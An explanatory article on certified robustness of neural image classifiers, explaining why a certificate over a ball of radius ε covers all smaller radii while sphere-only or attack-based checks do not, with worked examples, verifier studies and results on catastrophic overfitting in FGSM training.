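# Does certified robustness at one perturbation size imply robustness at smaller sizes?

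## What does it mean to certify a classifier at a perturbation size?

In certified robustness research, people prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a classifier's output. Researchers have known since about 2013 that a neural network can label photographs accurately and still change its output when someone adjusts the pixels by amounts too small to notice. Many early defences were tested against the attacks known at the time, but other researchers kept finding attacks that succeeded, so part of the field turned to proof instead. Each proof specifies the size, ε, of the changes it covers. Whether it also tells us something about smaller changes depends on what "robust at size ε" means, and researchers use the phrase in more than one way.

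### Scores, margins and adversarial examples

A neural classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image represented as a list of pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, and computes a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods, uses this setup, as does most of the literature.

The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. The prediction changes when the margin falls below zero. Margins of 0.01 and 10 yield the same prediction, but a much smaller change in the scores is enough to change it when the margin is 0.01.

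For example, suppose a classifier labels two-pixel images as "bright" or "dark". For pixels x₁ and x₂, the bright score is 3x₁ + 4x₂, and the dark score is always 3. The image (0.5, 0.5) has a bright score of 3.5, so the classifier predicts bright with a margin of 0.5. Subtracting 0.08 from both pixels lowers the bright score to 2.94, which changes the margin to −0.06 and the prediction to dark.

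The change (−0.08, −0.08) is a perturbation, usually written δ. The image it produces is an adversarial example, which is an input within the allowed distance of the original that gets a different prediction. Some writers require the new prediction to differ from the true label, and others require it to differ from the original prediction. The two definitions agree when the classifier labels the original image correctly.

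### Measuring the size of a change

Three measures dominate work on images, and *Feature Squeezing* (2017) gives the formula for each. The ℓ∞ size of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 size is ordinary straight-line distance: square the changes, add them up and take the root. The ℓ0 size is the number of pixels that change at all, however much they change. (Strictly speaking ℓ0 is a count and not a norm, since doubling a perturbation leaves it the same, but everybody lists it with the others.)

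| Change to the two pixels | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | ℓ0 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.03, −0.04) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 2 |
| (0.05, 0) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |

The change in the upper row is smaller than the change in the lower row under ℓ∞, equal under ℓ2, and larger under ℓ0. So "a smaller perturbation" has a definite meaning only once we choose a distance measure. None of the three matches human perception very well. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) built attacks for all three and left the search for a good distance measure to future work.

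For a given measure of perturbation size, the radius ε is the largest size allowed. The ball of radius ε around an input x contains every input at distance at most ε from x, and the sphere contains only those at distance exactly ε. For two-pixel images, the ℓ2 ball is a disc and its sphere is the circle around the edge. The ℓ∞ ball is a filled square with sides of length 2ε, and its sphere is the square's outline.

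### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proof that the prediction is the same for every input in a stated set. When the set is a ball, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, define it as a radius R > 0 for which the following holds:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ R, f(x′) = f(x).

Here f(x) is the predicted class and ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs. The condition must hold for every input in the ball, and there are infinitely many, so nobody can certify it by checking them one at a time. The usual alternative is to bound the margin. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) states that a network is robust on a ball if and only if the smallest margin anywhere in the ball is positive.

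In the two-pixel example, a perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) changes the margin by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is never below −5 times the ℓ2 size of the perturbation, where 5 is the length of the vector (3, 4). Perturbations of ℓ2 size up to 0.09 therefore leave a margin of at least 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05, which certifies the whole disc. The same argument certifies any ℓ2 radius below 0.1. In ℓ∞ the limit is 0.5/7, or about 0.071. In ℓ0 there is no certificate even for a single pixel, because lowering x₂ alone to 0.3 flips the prediction.

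### What a failed attack proves

An attack is a search for an adversarial example. The simplest well-known attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes which direction of change in each pixel raises the classifier's loss (the quantity that training is meant to reduce), then moves every pixel by exactly ε in that direction. This produces one candidate. Projected gradient descent repeats smaller steps of the same kind, often from several random starting points, and pulls the result back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. It evaluates more candidates, but still only finitely many.

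Suppose someone attacks the two-pixel image at ℓ∞ radius 0.08 and tries only (+0.08, −0.08). The margin there is 0.42, so the attack fails, even though the classification flips at (−0.08, −0.08), another corner of the same square. This mistake is much harder to spot with thousands of pixels and a network with many nonlinear steps. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, treats a failed attack as ambiguous, because the model may be robust or the search may have missed a better perturbation.

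An attack can fail even when adversarial examples exist, and this has misled evaluations of published defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine uncertified defences from ICLR 2018. Seven seemed strong only because their gradients were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker, which stalled gradient-based searches without removing the adversarial examples. Attacks designed around this problem defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. Evaluations were slow to improve, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts a later study that broke all thirteen of the defences it tested, which dated from 2018 to 2020.

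A single successful attack is still conclusive, because it produces an input that fools the classifier. Attacks and certificates together also give upper and lower bounds on how many inputs are robust, as both Li and colleagues and *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) observe. If attacks break 40 of 100 test images and certificates cover 35, then between 35 and 60 are robust. The 25 images that are neither broken nor certified remain unknown until someone finds a better attack or a better proof. When an attack fails, *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which deals with paraphrases that fool text classifiers, recommends reporting the search procedure alongside the result, and that seems the right minimum for images too.

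### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a radius, and tries to determine whether the prediction is constant on the ball. It returns "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if the property holds whenever the program returns "true", and complete if the program returns "true" whenever the property holds. In common usage, completeness also covers the negative case, so a complete verifier, given enough time, either certifies the ball or finds an input in it with a different prediction.

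Soundness and completeness are independent. A program that returns "unknown" for every question is sound but useless. A program that runs an attack and returns "true" whenever the attack finds nothing is complete in the narrower sense, as Szász and colleagues note, because the attack will never find an adversarial example where none exists. But the program is not sound, so its "true" is not a certificate. Even specialists blur this distinction. The yearly verification contest, VNN-COMP, has no independent source of correct answers for most of its problems. Troxell and colleagues point out that when no entrant produces a counterexample, the contest treats the problem as robust, on the assumption that the verifiers are sound.

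For networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, exact verification is NP-complete, so the running time of every known complete verifier can increase very rapidly as the network grows. Incomplete verifiers instead compute a lower bound on the smallest margin in the ball. If the bound is positive, the classifier is certified on that ball. If it is negative, the verifier returns "unknown", because the true margin may still be positive.

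A construction from Troxell and colleagues shows how a verifier can fail to certify a safe ball. The margin is 0.5 + ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s), where s is an intermediate value that ranges from −2 to 2 over the ball. ReLU(s + 1) is never smaller than ReLU(s), so the margin never drops below 0.5. A crude verifier bounds the two terms separately, combining the lowest value of ReLU(s + 1), which is 0, with the highest value of ReLU(s), which is 2, to get a lower bound of −1.5. No single input produces both values, but separate bounds ignore this, so the verifier returns "unknown" even though the ball is safe. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that relying on one loose verifier can lead people to underestimate a model's robustness.

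Other certificates are probabilistic and have a small chance of error that the user chooses. They come mostly from randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote.

### Constant is not the same as correct

A certificate on a ball proves that the prediction is the same throughout the ball, but not that it is correct. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier that outputs the same class with the same confidence for every input. Certification succeeds everywhere, even though the predictions carry no information about the input. They add that an adversarial example can itself have a certificate if it lies far enough inside the region of the wrong class. The Shadow Attack, which *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes, aims for this. It makes large changes to an image,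 with penalties that keep them smooth, until the altered image lies in the middle of a large ball with a single label.

For this reason researchers usually report certified accuracy. At radius r, this is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at radius r or more. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 test images correctly and a verifier certifies 80 of the 100, including 6 that the model gets wrong. Certified accuracy is then 74 per cent. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues) mentions that some studies of robust accuracy leave out the misclassified inputs. Those studies would give the same model 74 out of 90, or 82 per cent, so comparing two papers requires checking which denominator each one uses.

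Even certified accuracy assumes that the original image's label is right for the whole ball, which can be wrong. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied a model with a certified accuracy of 87 per cent on the MNIST handwritten digits at ℓ∞ radius 0.4. That radius lets every pixel change by two fifths of its full range, which is enough to turn one digit into another. They altered test images within this limit so that people would read a different number, then asked people to label the results. On the images they altered by hand, the model agreed with the human labels only 12 per cent of the time. The certificates were still valid because the model's prediction had not changed, although the digit had.

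### Three readings of "robust at size ε"

Apart from the matter of correctness, "this classifier is robust at size ε around x" can mean any of these:

- **The ball reading:** no perturbation of size ε or less changes the prediction.
- **The sphere reading:** no perturbation of size exactly ε changes the prediction.
- **The tested reading:** none of the perturbations of size about ε that somebody tried changed the prediction.

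Jin and colleagues use the ball reading in their definition, and a sound verifier establishes it when its input set is a ball. The sphere reading is close to what the words suggest in ordinary English, though it would be an odd property to want. The fast gradient sign method probes only the sphere when it moves pixels by the full ε. An attack result supports only the tested reading, even when the attack could search the interior of the ball.

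Published accuracy figures can look alike whether they come from attacks or from proofs. Athalye and colleagues list 47 per cent accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 0.031 for one adversarially trained model (one whose training included attacked images). That figure measures how often their attacks failed, whereas the digit classifier's 87 per cent at radius 0.4 is based on proofs.

If "robust at size ε" means that no perturbation of size ε or less changes the classifier's label for x, then it implies robustness at every smaller size, because each smaller ball around x lies inside the larger one. The implication does not hold if the phrase covers only perturbations of exactly size ε, or only the perturbations that were tested, because neither definition rules out a different label for some inputs closer to x.

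## When does a certificate at one size cover all smaller sizes?

Let S(ε) be the set of inputs that a certificate at size ε covers. This is usually the ball of radius ε around x, but it could be any set that depends on a size. The certificate guarantees that f(z) = f(x) for every z in S(ε). If S(ε′) is a subset of S(ε), then every z in S(ε′) is also in S(ε), so f(z) = f(x) there too.

Balls satisfy the subset condition because if ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε′ and ε′ ≤ ε, then ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε. The certificate for the two-pixel image at ℓ2 radius 0.09 therefore also holds at radii 0.05 and 0.001.

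The proof holds for any function f, even one that is discontinuous or inaccurate, such as a lookup table filled in at random. It also holds for any certification method, as long as the certificate is valid. So if one team certifies a classifier at radius 0.09 and another fools it at 0.05, on the same input and in the same norm, at least one of them has made a mistake.

Failures carry over from smaller sizes to larger ones. An adversarial example inside the smaller ball is also inside the larger one, so a classifier that fails at 0.05 also fails at 0.09.

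The argument needs a claim about *every* element of the set, because a guarantee about most of a ball can get worse as the ball shrinks. For example, if the input x is 0 on the number line and a classifier gives a different label only to numbers between 0 and 0.01, then 99.5 per cent of the interval from −1 to 1 keeps the label of x, but only half of the interval from −0.01 to 0.01 does.

### What has to stay fixed

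A certificate at one size covers a smaller size only if the classifier, input, norm and allowed set stay the same. Retraining a network, compressing it or adding a preprocessing step produces a different classifier, for which the old certificate may fail at every radius above zero. A certificate also applies only to perturbations of one input, so certifying one photograph of a lorry proves nothing about a very different photograph of the same lorry.

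Changing the norm is an easier mistake to make, because the radii still look comparable. The two-pixel image is certified at ℓ2 radius 0.09, yet its label flips under the change (−0.08, −0.08). That change has ℓ∞ size 0.08, which is less than 0.09, but its ℓ2 size is about 0.113, so it lies outside the certified disc.

A certificate covers smaller perturbations only if the altered input stays in the allowed set, and many certificates allow only valid images. The definition of robustness in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (Croce and Hein, 2019) requires the altered input to stay in a set S, for example the images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier of a single pixel changes its label when the value passes 1.02, and the pixel has the value 0.95. No valid value changes the label, so a certificate restricted to valid images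 holds at radius 0.1. But if the software that feeds the classifier lets values go above 1, a change of 0.08 flips the prediction, which doesn't contradict the certificate because the new value is outside the set it covers.

### The critical radius

The critical radius of x is the distance from x to the nearest input with a different prediction. Croce and Hein define it as the size of the smallest perturbation that keeps the input in the allowed set and makes some other class score at least as high as the correct one. Under their definition, an input the classifier already gets wrong has a critical radius of zero.

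A radius is robust if the prediction is constant on the ball of that radius around x. Radius zero is robust because that ball contains only x, and if a radius is robust, every smaller one is too. The robust radii therefore form an interval from zero up to the critical radius. For example, no classifier can be robust at 0.1, fail at 0.2 and be robust again at 0.3. This holds for balls but not for spheres, since a network can be robust on a sphere without being robust in the ball. If the classifier gives every input the same label, the interval has no upper end.

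Whether an image is robust at the critical radius itself depends on whether a tie counts as a change in prediction. The two-pixel image has a critical radius of 0.1 in ℓ2, and the worst change of that size brings the margin to exactly zero. If the prediction changes only when the margin falls below zero, the image is robust at 0.1. Croce and Hein treat a tie as a change, so under their definition it isn't. The distinction makes no practical difference, but it explains why some papers define the critical radius as the largest safe perturbation and others as the smallest harmful one.

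### Certificates for nearby inputs

A certificate for x also gives a smaller certificate to each input inside its ball. Let x have a certificate of radius R, and let y be an input at distance d from x, with d less than R. If z lies within R − d of y, the triangle inequality gives

‖z − x‖ ≤ ‖z − y‖ + ‖y − x‖ ≤ (R − d) + d = R.

So y and z both lie in the certified ball around x and have the same prediction as x. This certifies y at radius R − d.

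The inherited radius is based on the worst case, in which y lies directly towards the decision boundary. The image (0.47, 0.46) is at distance 0.05 from (0.5, 0.5), so with R = 0.09 it inherits a radius of 0.04, close to its critical radius of 0.05. The image (0.53, 0.54), at the same distance on the other side, also inherits 0.04, but its critical radius is 0.15.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2022), in *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble*, use the inequality to enlarge certificates. Suppose an image has a certificate of radius 0.3, and a search finds a neighbour at distance 0.1 with a certificate of radius 0.5. The original image then has a certificate of radius 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Any neighbour that gives more than 0.3 is an improvement, so the search doesn't have to find the best one. They applied this to randomized smoothing, where the standard formula already gives the largest radius possible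 from the class scores at the image alone. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, this enlarged the certificates of more than 80 per cent of images, by about 5 per cent on average.

Overlapping certified balls can also be merged, because any input in the overlap has the same prediction as both centres, so the label is constant across both balls. Cullen and colleagues found that a third ball helped move the nearest uncovered point farther away, but the number of balls needed to extend the region much further grows exponentially with the dimension.

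### Converting between norms

A certificate in one norm covers some radius in every other norm, because a small enough ball of one shape fits inside a ball of another. The ℓ1 size of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels. For an input made of n numbers,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖2 ≤ ‖δ‖1 and ‖δ‖2 ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞.

The last inequality holds because the squared ℓ2 size adds up n squares, none of which exceeds the square of the largest change. An ℓ2 certificate of radius ε therefore covers ℓ1 radius ε and ℓ∞ radius ε/√n. The other conversions follow in the same way:

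| Certificate of radius ε in | ℓ1 radius covered | ℓ2 radius covered | ℓ∞ radius covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ε | ε/√n | ε/n |
| ℓ2 | ε | ε | ε/√n |
| ℓ∞ | ε | ε | ε |

With two pixels, the critical ℓ2 radius of 0.1 converts to an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.0707, close to the 0.0714 given by direct calculation. The conversion loses much more with real images. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has n = 3,072, so the conversion divides the radius by about 55. An ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 then covers an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.009, or just over 2 of the 255 steps of pixel brightness.

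Croce and Hein claim that models with a proof in one norm have no guarantee in the others. Taken literally, this is too strong, since the table always gives some guarantee, but in high dimensions it is often too small to be useful. They also attacked normally trained models in both ℓ1 and ℓ∞, and at the radii they used, no adversarial example from either attack lay in the other norm's ball.

If one ball contains the other, a certificate for the outer ball also covers the inner one, as *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) points out. If neither contains the other, having both certificates helps a little. That paper uses an ℓ1 radius of 12 and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. For CIFAR-10 images, Croce and Hein's exact formula shows that the union of these two balls contains an ℓ2 ball of radius about 0.22, well below the ℓ2 radius of 0.5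 that researchers usually aim for.

A linear classifier with the same two certificates does better, reaching about 0.6. Its decision boundaries are flat, so if two sets lie on the same side of a boundary, every line segment between them does too. Unlike the subset proof, this improvement depends on the shape of the classifier. Croce and Hein extend it to ReLU networks by working inside the region around x where the network is linear.

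### Which other perturbations are nested?

The subset proof works for any family of perturbations in which each smaller set lies inside the larger ones. Such a family is nested. The wording of the specification usually settles whether a family has this property:

| Perturbation | Nested? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At most k pixels change | Yes | An image with 3 altered pixels also has at most 5 |
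| Rotation by up to 30 degrees | Yes | The range includes every smaller angle |
| Brightness shift up to β | Yes | The range includes every smaller shift |
| Rotation by exactly 30 degrees | No | A 20-degree rotation is a different image |
| Exactly k words replaced by different ones | No | A text with 3 new words doesn't have 5 |
| Corruption at severity 5 | No | The image at severity 1 isn't among those at severity 5 |

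In the row about text, the family is not nested because each replacement must be a different word. If a replacement could be the original word, "replace five words" would include replacing three and leaving two unchanged, and the family would be nested. Verifiers for pixel changes similarly let each pixel in a chosen set of five take any value, including its original one, so they also cover images in which fewer than five change.

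*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) defines the "at most ε pixels" set in this way and presents a verifier for it. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, far too many to check one by one. The verifier groups the cases by limiting how many of the altered pixels may lie outside a chosen part of the image. The subset argument then applies within a single budget of five pixels. If the verifier proves a group safe, every group inside it with a tighter limit is also safe, so the verifier can skip those.

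One family of perturbations can also lie inside another. A brightness shift of b adds b to every pixel, so its ℓ∞ size is |b|. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius 0.1 therefore covers all brightness shifts up to 0.1. A certificate for brightness shifts does not cover the ℓ∞ ball, because most perturbations in the ball change different pixels by different amounts.

### The Airbus runway study

In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) used the ordering of perturbation sizes to save computing time. The study, a collaboration between the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Airbus, tested a prototype network that sorts 32 × 32 greyscale images into aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. The network, which Airbus doesn't intend to put into a product, has roughly 8,000 ReLU units and labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly.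 The European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects formal verification to become one way of showing that a neural network meets its requirements, but notes that current tools handle only limited problems.

The study defined three sets of altered images:

- **Noise:** every image within ℓ∞ distance ε of the original.
- **Brightness:** every image made by adding the same number b to all pixels, with |b| ≤ β.
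- **Contrast:** every image made by multiplying each pixel's difference from a fixed value μ by a factor c, with |c − 1| ≤ γ.

Each family is nested; the contrast family is nested because μ stays fixed. When noise and brightness act together, the size is a pair (ε, β). A proof at one pair covers every pair in which neither number is larger, but it doesn't cover a pair with less noise and a bigger brightness shift.

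For each image, Elboher and colleagues wanted to determine robustness at every point of a grid with five noise levels, from 0 to 0.2, and six brightness shifts, from 0 to 0.5. Their search starts at the highest noise level with no brightness shift. If the verifier finds a counterexample, it also works for every larger shift at that noise level, so the row is settled and the search moves to the next lower noise level. If the verifier proves robustness, the proof also covers every lower noise level at that shift, so the column is settled and the search moves to the next larger shift. Each call settles a row or a column, so the search needs at most ten calls for the thirty points if the verifier always returns an answer.

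The verifier didn't always return an answer, even with a limit of 22,500 seconds (over six hours) per query. After a time-out, the program marks that point as unknown and searches the rest of the column separately. Over the 1,097 images whose analysis finished within 80 hours, the program called the verifier 13,231 times, about twelve per image, and deduced 59 per cent of the answers without a call. Contrast has only one parameter, so a binary search over nine values of γ was enough. That search used 3,915 calls and deduced the other 62 per cent.

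These savings don't make the results less rigorous if the verifier is sound. If it isn't, a single wrong proof can produce wrong answers at several grid points instead of one. Elboher and colleagues hope to use a version of their verifier, Marabou, that produces checkable proofs.

They conclude that the network is far more vulnerable to noise than to brightness changes. At brightness 0.1 without noise, the verifier proved 1,073 of the 1,097 images robust. At noise 0.1 without a brightness shift, it proved only 14 robust and found counterexamples for 829. The noise set at 0.1 contains the whole brightness set at 0.1, so no network could be more vulnerable to brightness changes than to noise at that size, and only the size of the gap is a finding about this network.

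### Searching for the critical radius

Because the robust radii form an interval, binary search can find the largest one. The search starts with a range of radii and runs the verifier at the middle one. If the verifier proves robustness, all smaller radii are also robust, and the search continues in the upper half. If it finds an adversarial example, no larger radius is robust, and the search continues in the lower half. With 200 candidate radii, eight queries are enough, as long as each one returns a proof or an adversarial example. An incomplete verifier can return "unknown" at a robust radius, which can send the search into the wrong half.

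Benchmark designers use the same procedure to find problems of suitable difficulty. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, searched radii between 0/255 and 16/255 for each image. They raised the radius when the verifier immediately proved the property, lowered it when the verifier immediately refuted the property, and stopped when the verifier had to split the problem into parts.

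Verification times vary greatly, so an ordinary binary search can wait an hour for one query. Bosman and colleagues ran k queries in parallel, a method called k-binary search. Suppose the program is testing radii a and b, with a smaller than b. If it proves robustness at b, it can stop the query at a, because robustness at b implies robustness at a. If it finds an adversarial example at a, it can stop the query at b, because the same example lies within b. Any other result narrows the range, and the program starts a new query in the part that remains.

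They tested the method on 12 fully connected networks for MNIST digits, using 200 ℓ∞ radii between 0.001 and 0.399 and a limit of one hour per query. The averages per image, over the training images, were:

| Queries at once (k) | Number of queries | Waiting time (s) | Processor time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.68 | 9,781 | 10,162 |
| 2 | 11.78 | 6,717 | 12,750 |
| 4 | 18.33 | 5,574 | 19,582 |
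| 8 | 28.51 | 4,433 | 27,234 |
| 16 | 22.46 | 5,878 | 15,657 |

Every k gave the same radii, so the choice of k affects only waiting time and computing resources. Running two queries in parallel cut the waiting time by about a third but used a quarter more processor time. Running eight cut it by more than half but used nearly three times the processor time, and with sixteen, each query had less memory available. Ordinary binary search averaged nearly 13 queries, compared with a theoretical maximum of 8. That maximum assumes that nearly every query gets an answer, but the searches lost an average of 1.68 answers to time-outs and memory errors.

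The critical radii varied widely between images. For one network, 93 per cent of the correctly classified training images were robust at radius 0.012, but only 66 per cent at 0.04. For 11 of the 12 networks, the radii were consistent, in a statistical test, with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. If the radii do follow this distribution, researchers could estimate a network's robustness at many radii from a modest sample of images, but passing such a test is fairly weak evidence for the exact shape. The radii did not differ significantly between training and test images.

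When a query times out, Bosman and colleagues record the largest radius proven robust, which is a lower bound on the critical radius. Several radii between this one and the smallest radius with a known adversarial example may remain unresolved. On the 12 MNIST networks with k = 2, such gaps occurred in only 61 of 2,301 cases. They were much more common in larger networks and in adversarially trained ones. For one traffic-sign network, they affected 85 per cent of the test images, and the average distance between the proven radius and the known failure was 0.029, over seven times the spacing of the radii tested. For one CIFAR-10 network, 62 per cent of the test images had no answer at any radius tried. Queries tend to be hardest near the critical radius, so time-outs are most likely at the radii needed to locate it.

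## When can a smaller change flip a prediction that a larger change leaves alone?

A smaller change can flip a prediction that a larger one does not if the classifier switches to another label near the input x and switches back farther out. A certificate for the whole ball around x rules this out, but checking only full-size changes does not. A network with just three ReLU units can be built to behave this way, and a popular shortcut for training robust image classifiers can produce similar behaviour by accident.

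### A network with one input

Let the input be a single number t, with x at t = 0, and define

h(t) = 5[ReLU(t − 0.3) − 2ReLU(t − 0.5) + ReLU(t − 0.7)].

Below t = 0.3 all three units output zero, so h is zero. Between 0.3 and 0.5 only the first unit is active, and h rises to 1. At 0.5 the second unit switches on, and its weight of −2 makes h fall as steeply as it rose. The third unit keeps h at zero from 0.7 onwards. The graph is flat apart from a triangular bump of height 1.

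The network gives the original class a score of 1 and the other class a score of 3h(t), so the margin is m(t) = 1 − 3h(t):

| t | −1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h(t) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| m(t) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The margin is zero where h = 1/3, at t = 11/30 (about 0.37) and t = 19/30 (about 0.63). The label flips for every t between these two values.

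On a line, the sphere of radius 1 around x = 0 consists of the points −1 and 1. The margin is 1 at both, so the network is robust at size 1 under the sphere reading. It is also robust on the spheres of radius 0.3 and 0.7, but a change of size 0.5 flips the label. Robustness on balls can't alternate like this, because each ball around x contains all the smaller ones. The critical radius is 11/30, so no sound verifier can certify the ball of radius 1.

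The example works at any scale. If the network multiplies its input by 255/8 before the first layer, the same thing happens at radius 8/255, a common choice for colour photographs. The label then stays the same for a change of 8 brightness steps but flips for changes of 3, 4 or 5.

### A region that never reaches the sphere

With one input, the sphere is only two points, so the example may seem to depend on the low dimension. Adding a second input that the network ignores doesn't rule this out, because the label then flips at every point (t₁, t₂) with t₁ between 11/30 and 19/30. These points form a strip across the plane that crosses the circle of radius 1 near (0.5, 0.87), so a check of the circle would find a flip.

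A second layer can close the strip off. Let the margin be

1 − 3ReLU(h(t₁) + h(t₂ + 0.5) − 1).

The term h(t₂ + 0.5) is the same bump, centred on t₂ = 0. Neither bump is higher than 1, so their sum exceeds 1 only where both are positive, and the outer ReLU removes everything else. Around (0.5, 0) the sum is 2 − 5(|t₁ − 0.5| + |t₂|). The margin is negative where the sum exceeds 4/3, which means

|t₁ − 0.5| + |t₂| < 2/15.

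This is a small diamond centred on (0.5, 0). Its nearest corner to x is at distance 11/30 and its farthest is at 19/30, in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The diamond is an enclosed region because it lies inside the ball of radius 1 and doesn't reach the sphere. Every point on the sphere has a margin of exactly 1, while the margin at (0.5, 0) is −2.

The construction extends to n inputs by adding one shifted bump for each extra input and subtracting n − 1 instead of 1. The region becomes very hard to hit by chance as n grows, filling 0.9 per cent of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 when n = 2 and less than one part in a thousand trillion when n = 10. The gradient at x doesn't help an attacker either, because the margin is flat there.

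### When checking the sphere is enough

Suppose a classifier is robust on the sphere of radius ε around an input x but gives another label to some input z inside the ball. Any path from z to the outside of the ball must cross the sphere, where every input has the same label as x. So a classifier that is robust on the sphere can fail inside the ball only if the sphere completely encloses a region with another label.

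If every point on a sphere centered at x has the same label as x, and the inputs with that label form a convex set, then no smaller change can flip the prediction. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The line through x and any other point z inside the sphere meets the sphere at two points, with z between them. Both points have the label of x, so z does too.

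Linear classifiers satisfy this condition. A linear classifier predicts class A only if A's score is at least as high as every other class's score. Each comparison restricts the input to one side of a flat boundary, so the inputs that pass all the comparisons form a convex set. With a linear classifier, checking the outline of the square or disc around the earlier two-pixel image would have been enough to rule out a changed prediction inside it.

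The convexity condition can hold for one class and fail for another. Suppose a classifier labels points in the plane A inside a disc and B outside it. The region labelled A is convex, so if every point on a circle around an A input is labelled A, every point inside the circle is too. This fails for B, whose region is not convex. A large circle around a B input can enclose the whole disc without touching it, so changes of that size leave the prediction at B while some smaller changes flip it to A.

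The proof also works under a weaker condition than convexity. Since x has the right label, it is enough that every point on the segment from x to each point of the sphere has that label too. The one-input network fails this condition because the segment from 0 to 1 passes through 0.5, which has a different label.

### The fast gradient sign method

Gradient attacks on image classifiers rely on a similar assumption about straight lines. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes

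x′ = x + ε · sgn(∇ₓℓ(x, y)),

where ∇ₓℓ is the gradient of the loss ℓ with respect to the pixels, y is the true label and sgn replaces each number by its sign. Every pixel moves by exactly ε, so x′ lies at a corner of the ℓ∞ ball and therefore on its sphere.

For a linear two-class classifier, this single step is the worst perturbation in the ball. In the two-pixel example, the loss rises as 3x₁ + 4x₂ falls, so FGSM subtracts ε from both pixels. This lowers the margin by 7ε, the most that any change of ℓ∞ size up to ε can lower it. At ε = 0.08, this step produces the flip found earlier. If the loss curves between x and x′, a shorter step in the same direction may raise the loss more than the full step does.

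Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after each short step:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sgn(∇ₓℓ(xᵗ, y))).

Here α is the step length and Π moves the result back into the ball if it has left. Because PGD visits points inside the ball and can change direction between steps, it can find adversarial examples that a single long step passes over.

People also use both attacks in adversarial training, which tries to minimise the highest loss anywhere in the ball, averaged over the training images. Finding that highest loss exactly is intractable, so they train on the output of an attack instead. Seven-step PGD needs seven extra gradient computations for each batch of images, while FGSM needs one. But FGSM training directly penalises mistakes only at x′, not halfway between x and x′. The hand-built one-input network, for example, would make no errors on the full-size examples at −1 and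 1.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, looked for mistakes of this kind in trained networks. They trained PreAct ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) and used ε = 8/255.

Their main subject was fast adversarial training, a variant of FGSM training due to Wong, Rice and Kolter. It adds random noise of up to ε to each pixel, then takes a gradient-sign step of length 1.25ε. The original recipe clips the result back into the ball. About five in eight pixel values end up at the full distance ε, because a pixel falls short only if its noise opposed the step by more than ε/4. One pixel at distance ε is enough to put an example on the sphere, so practically every training example lies there.

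In the plotted run, accuracy on PGD-attacked training images fell sharply at epoch 22, recovered between epochs 45 and 72, and then collapsed permanently. During the final collapse, accuracy under FGSM rose towards 100 per cent while accuracy under PGD fell to zero. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. The network does well against the attack used in training but badly against stronger attacks, whereas in ordinary overfitting it does well on its training images but badly on new ones.

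The table shows percentage accuracy on test images at the end of training, averaged over three runs. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks, and GradAlign is a training method that penalises the network when the gradient changes direction near an image.

| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adversarial training | 84.5 | 95.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
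| GradAlign | 83.9 | 44.3 | 31.7 | 30.9 | 13.6 |
| Kim and colleagues, 3 checkpoints | 87.7 | 50.5 | 33.9 | 32.3 | 3.9 |
| PGD training, 7 steps | 84.4 | 51.5 | 40.5 | 39.4 | 11.1 |

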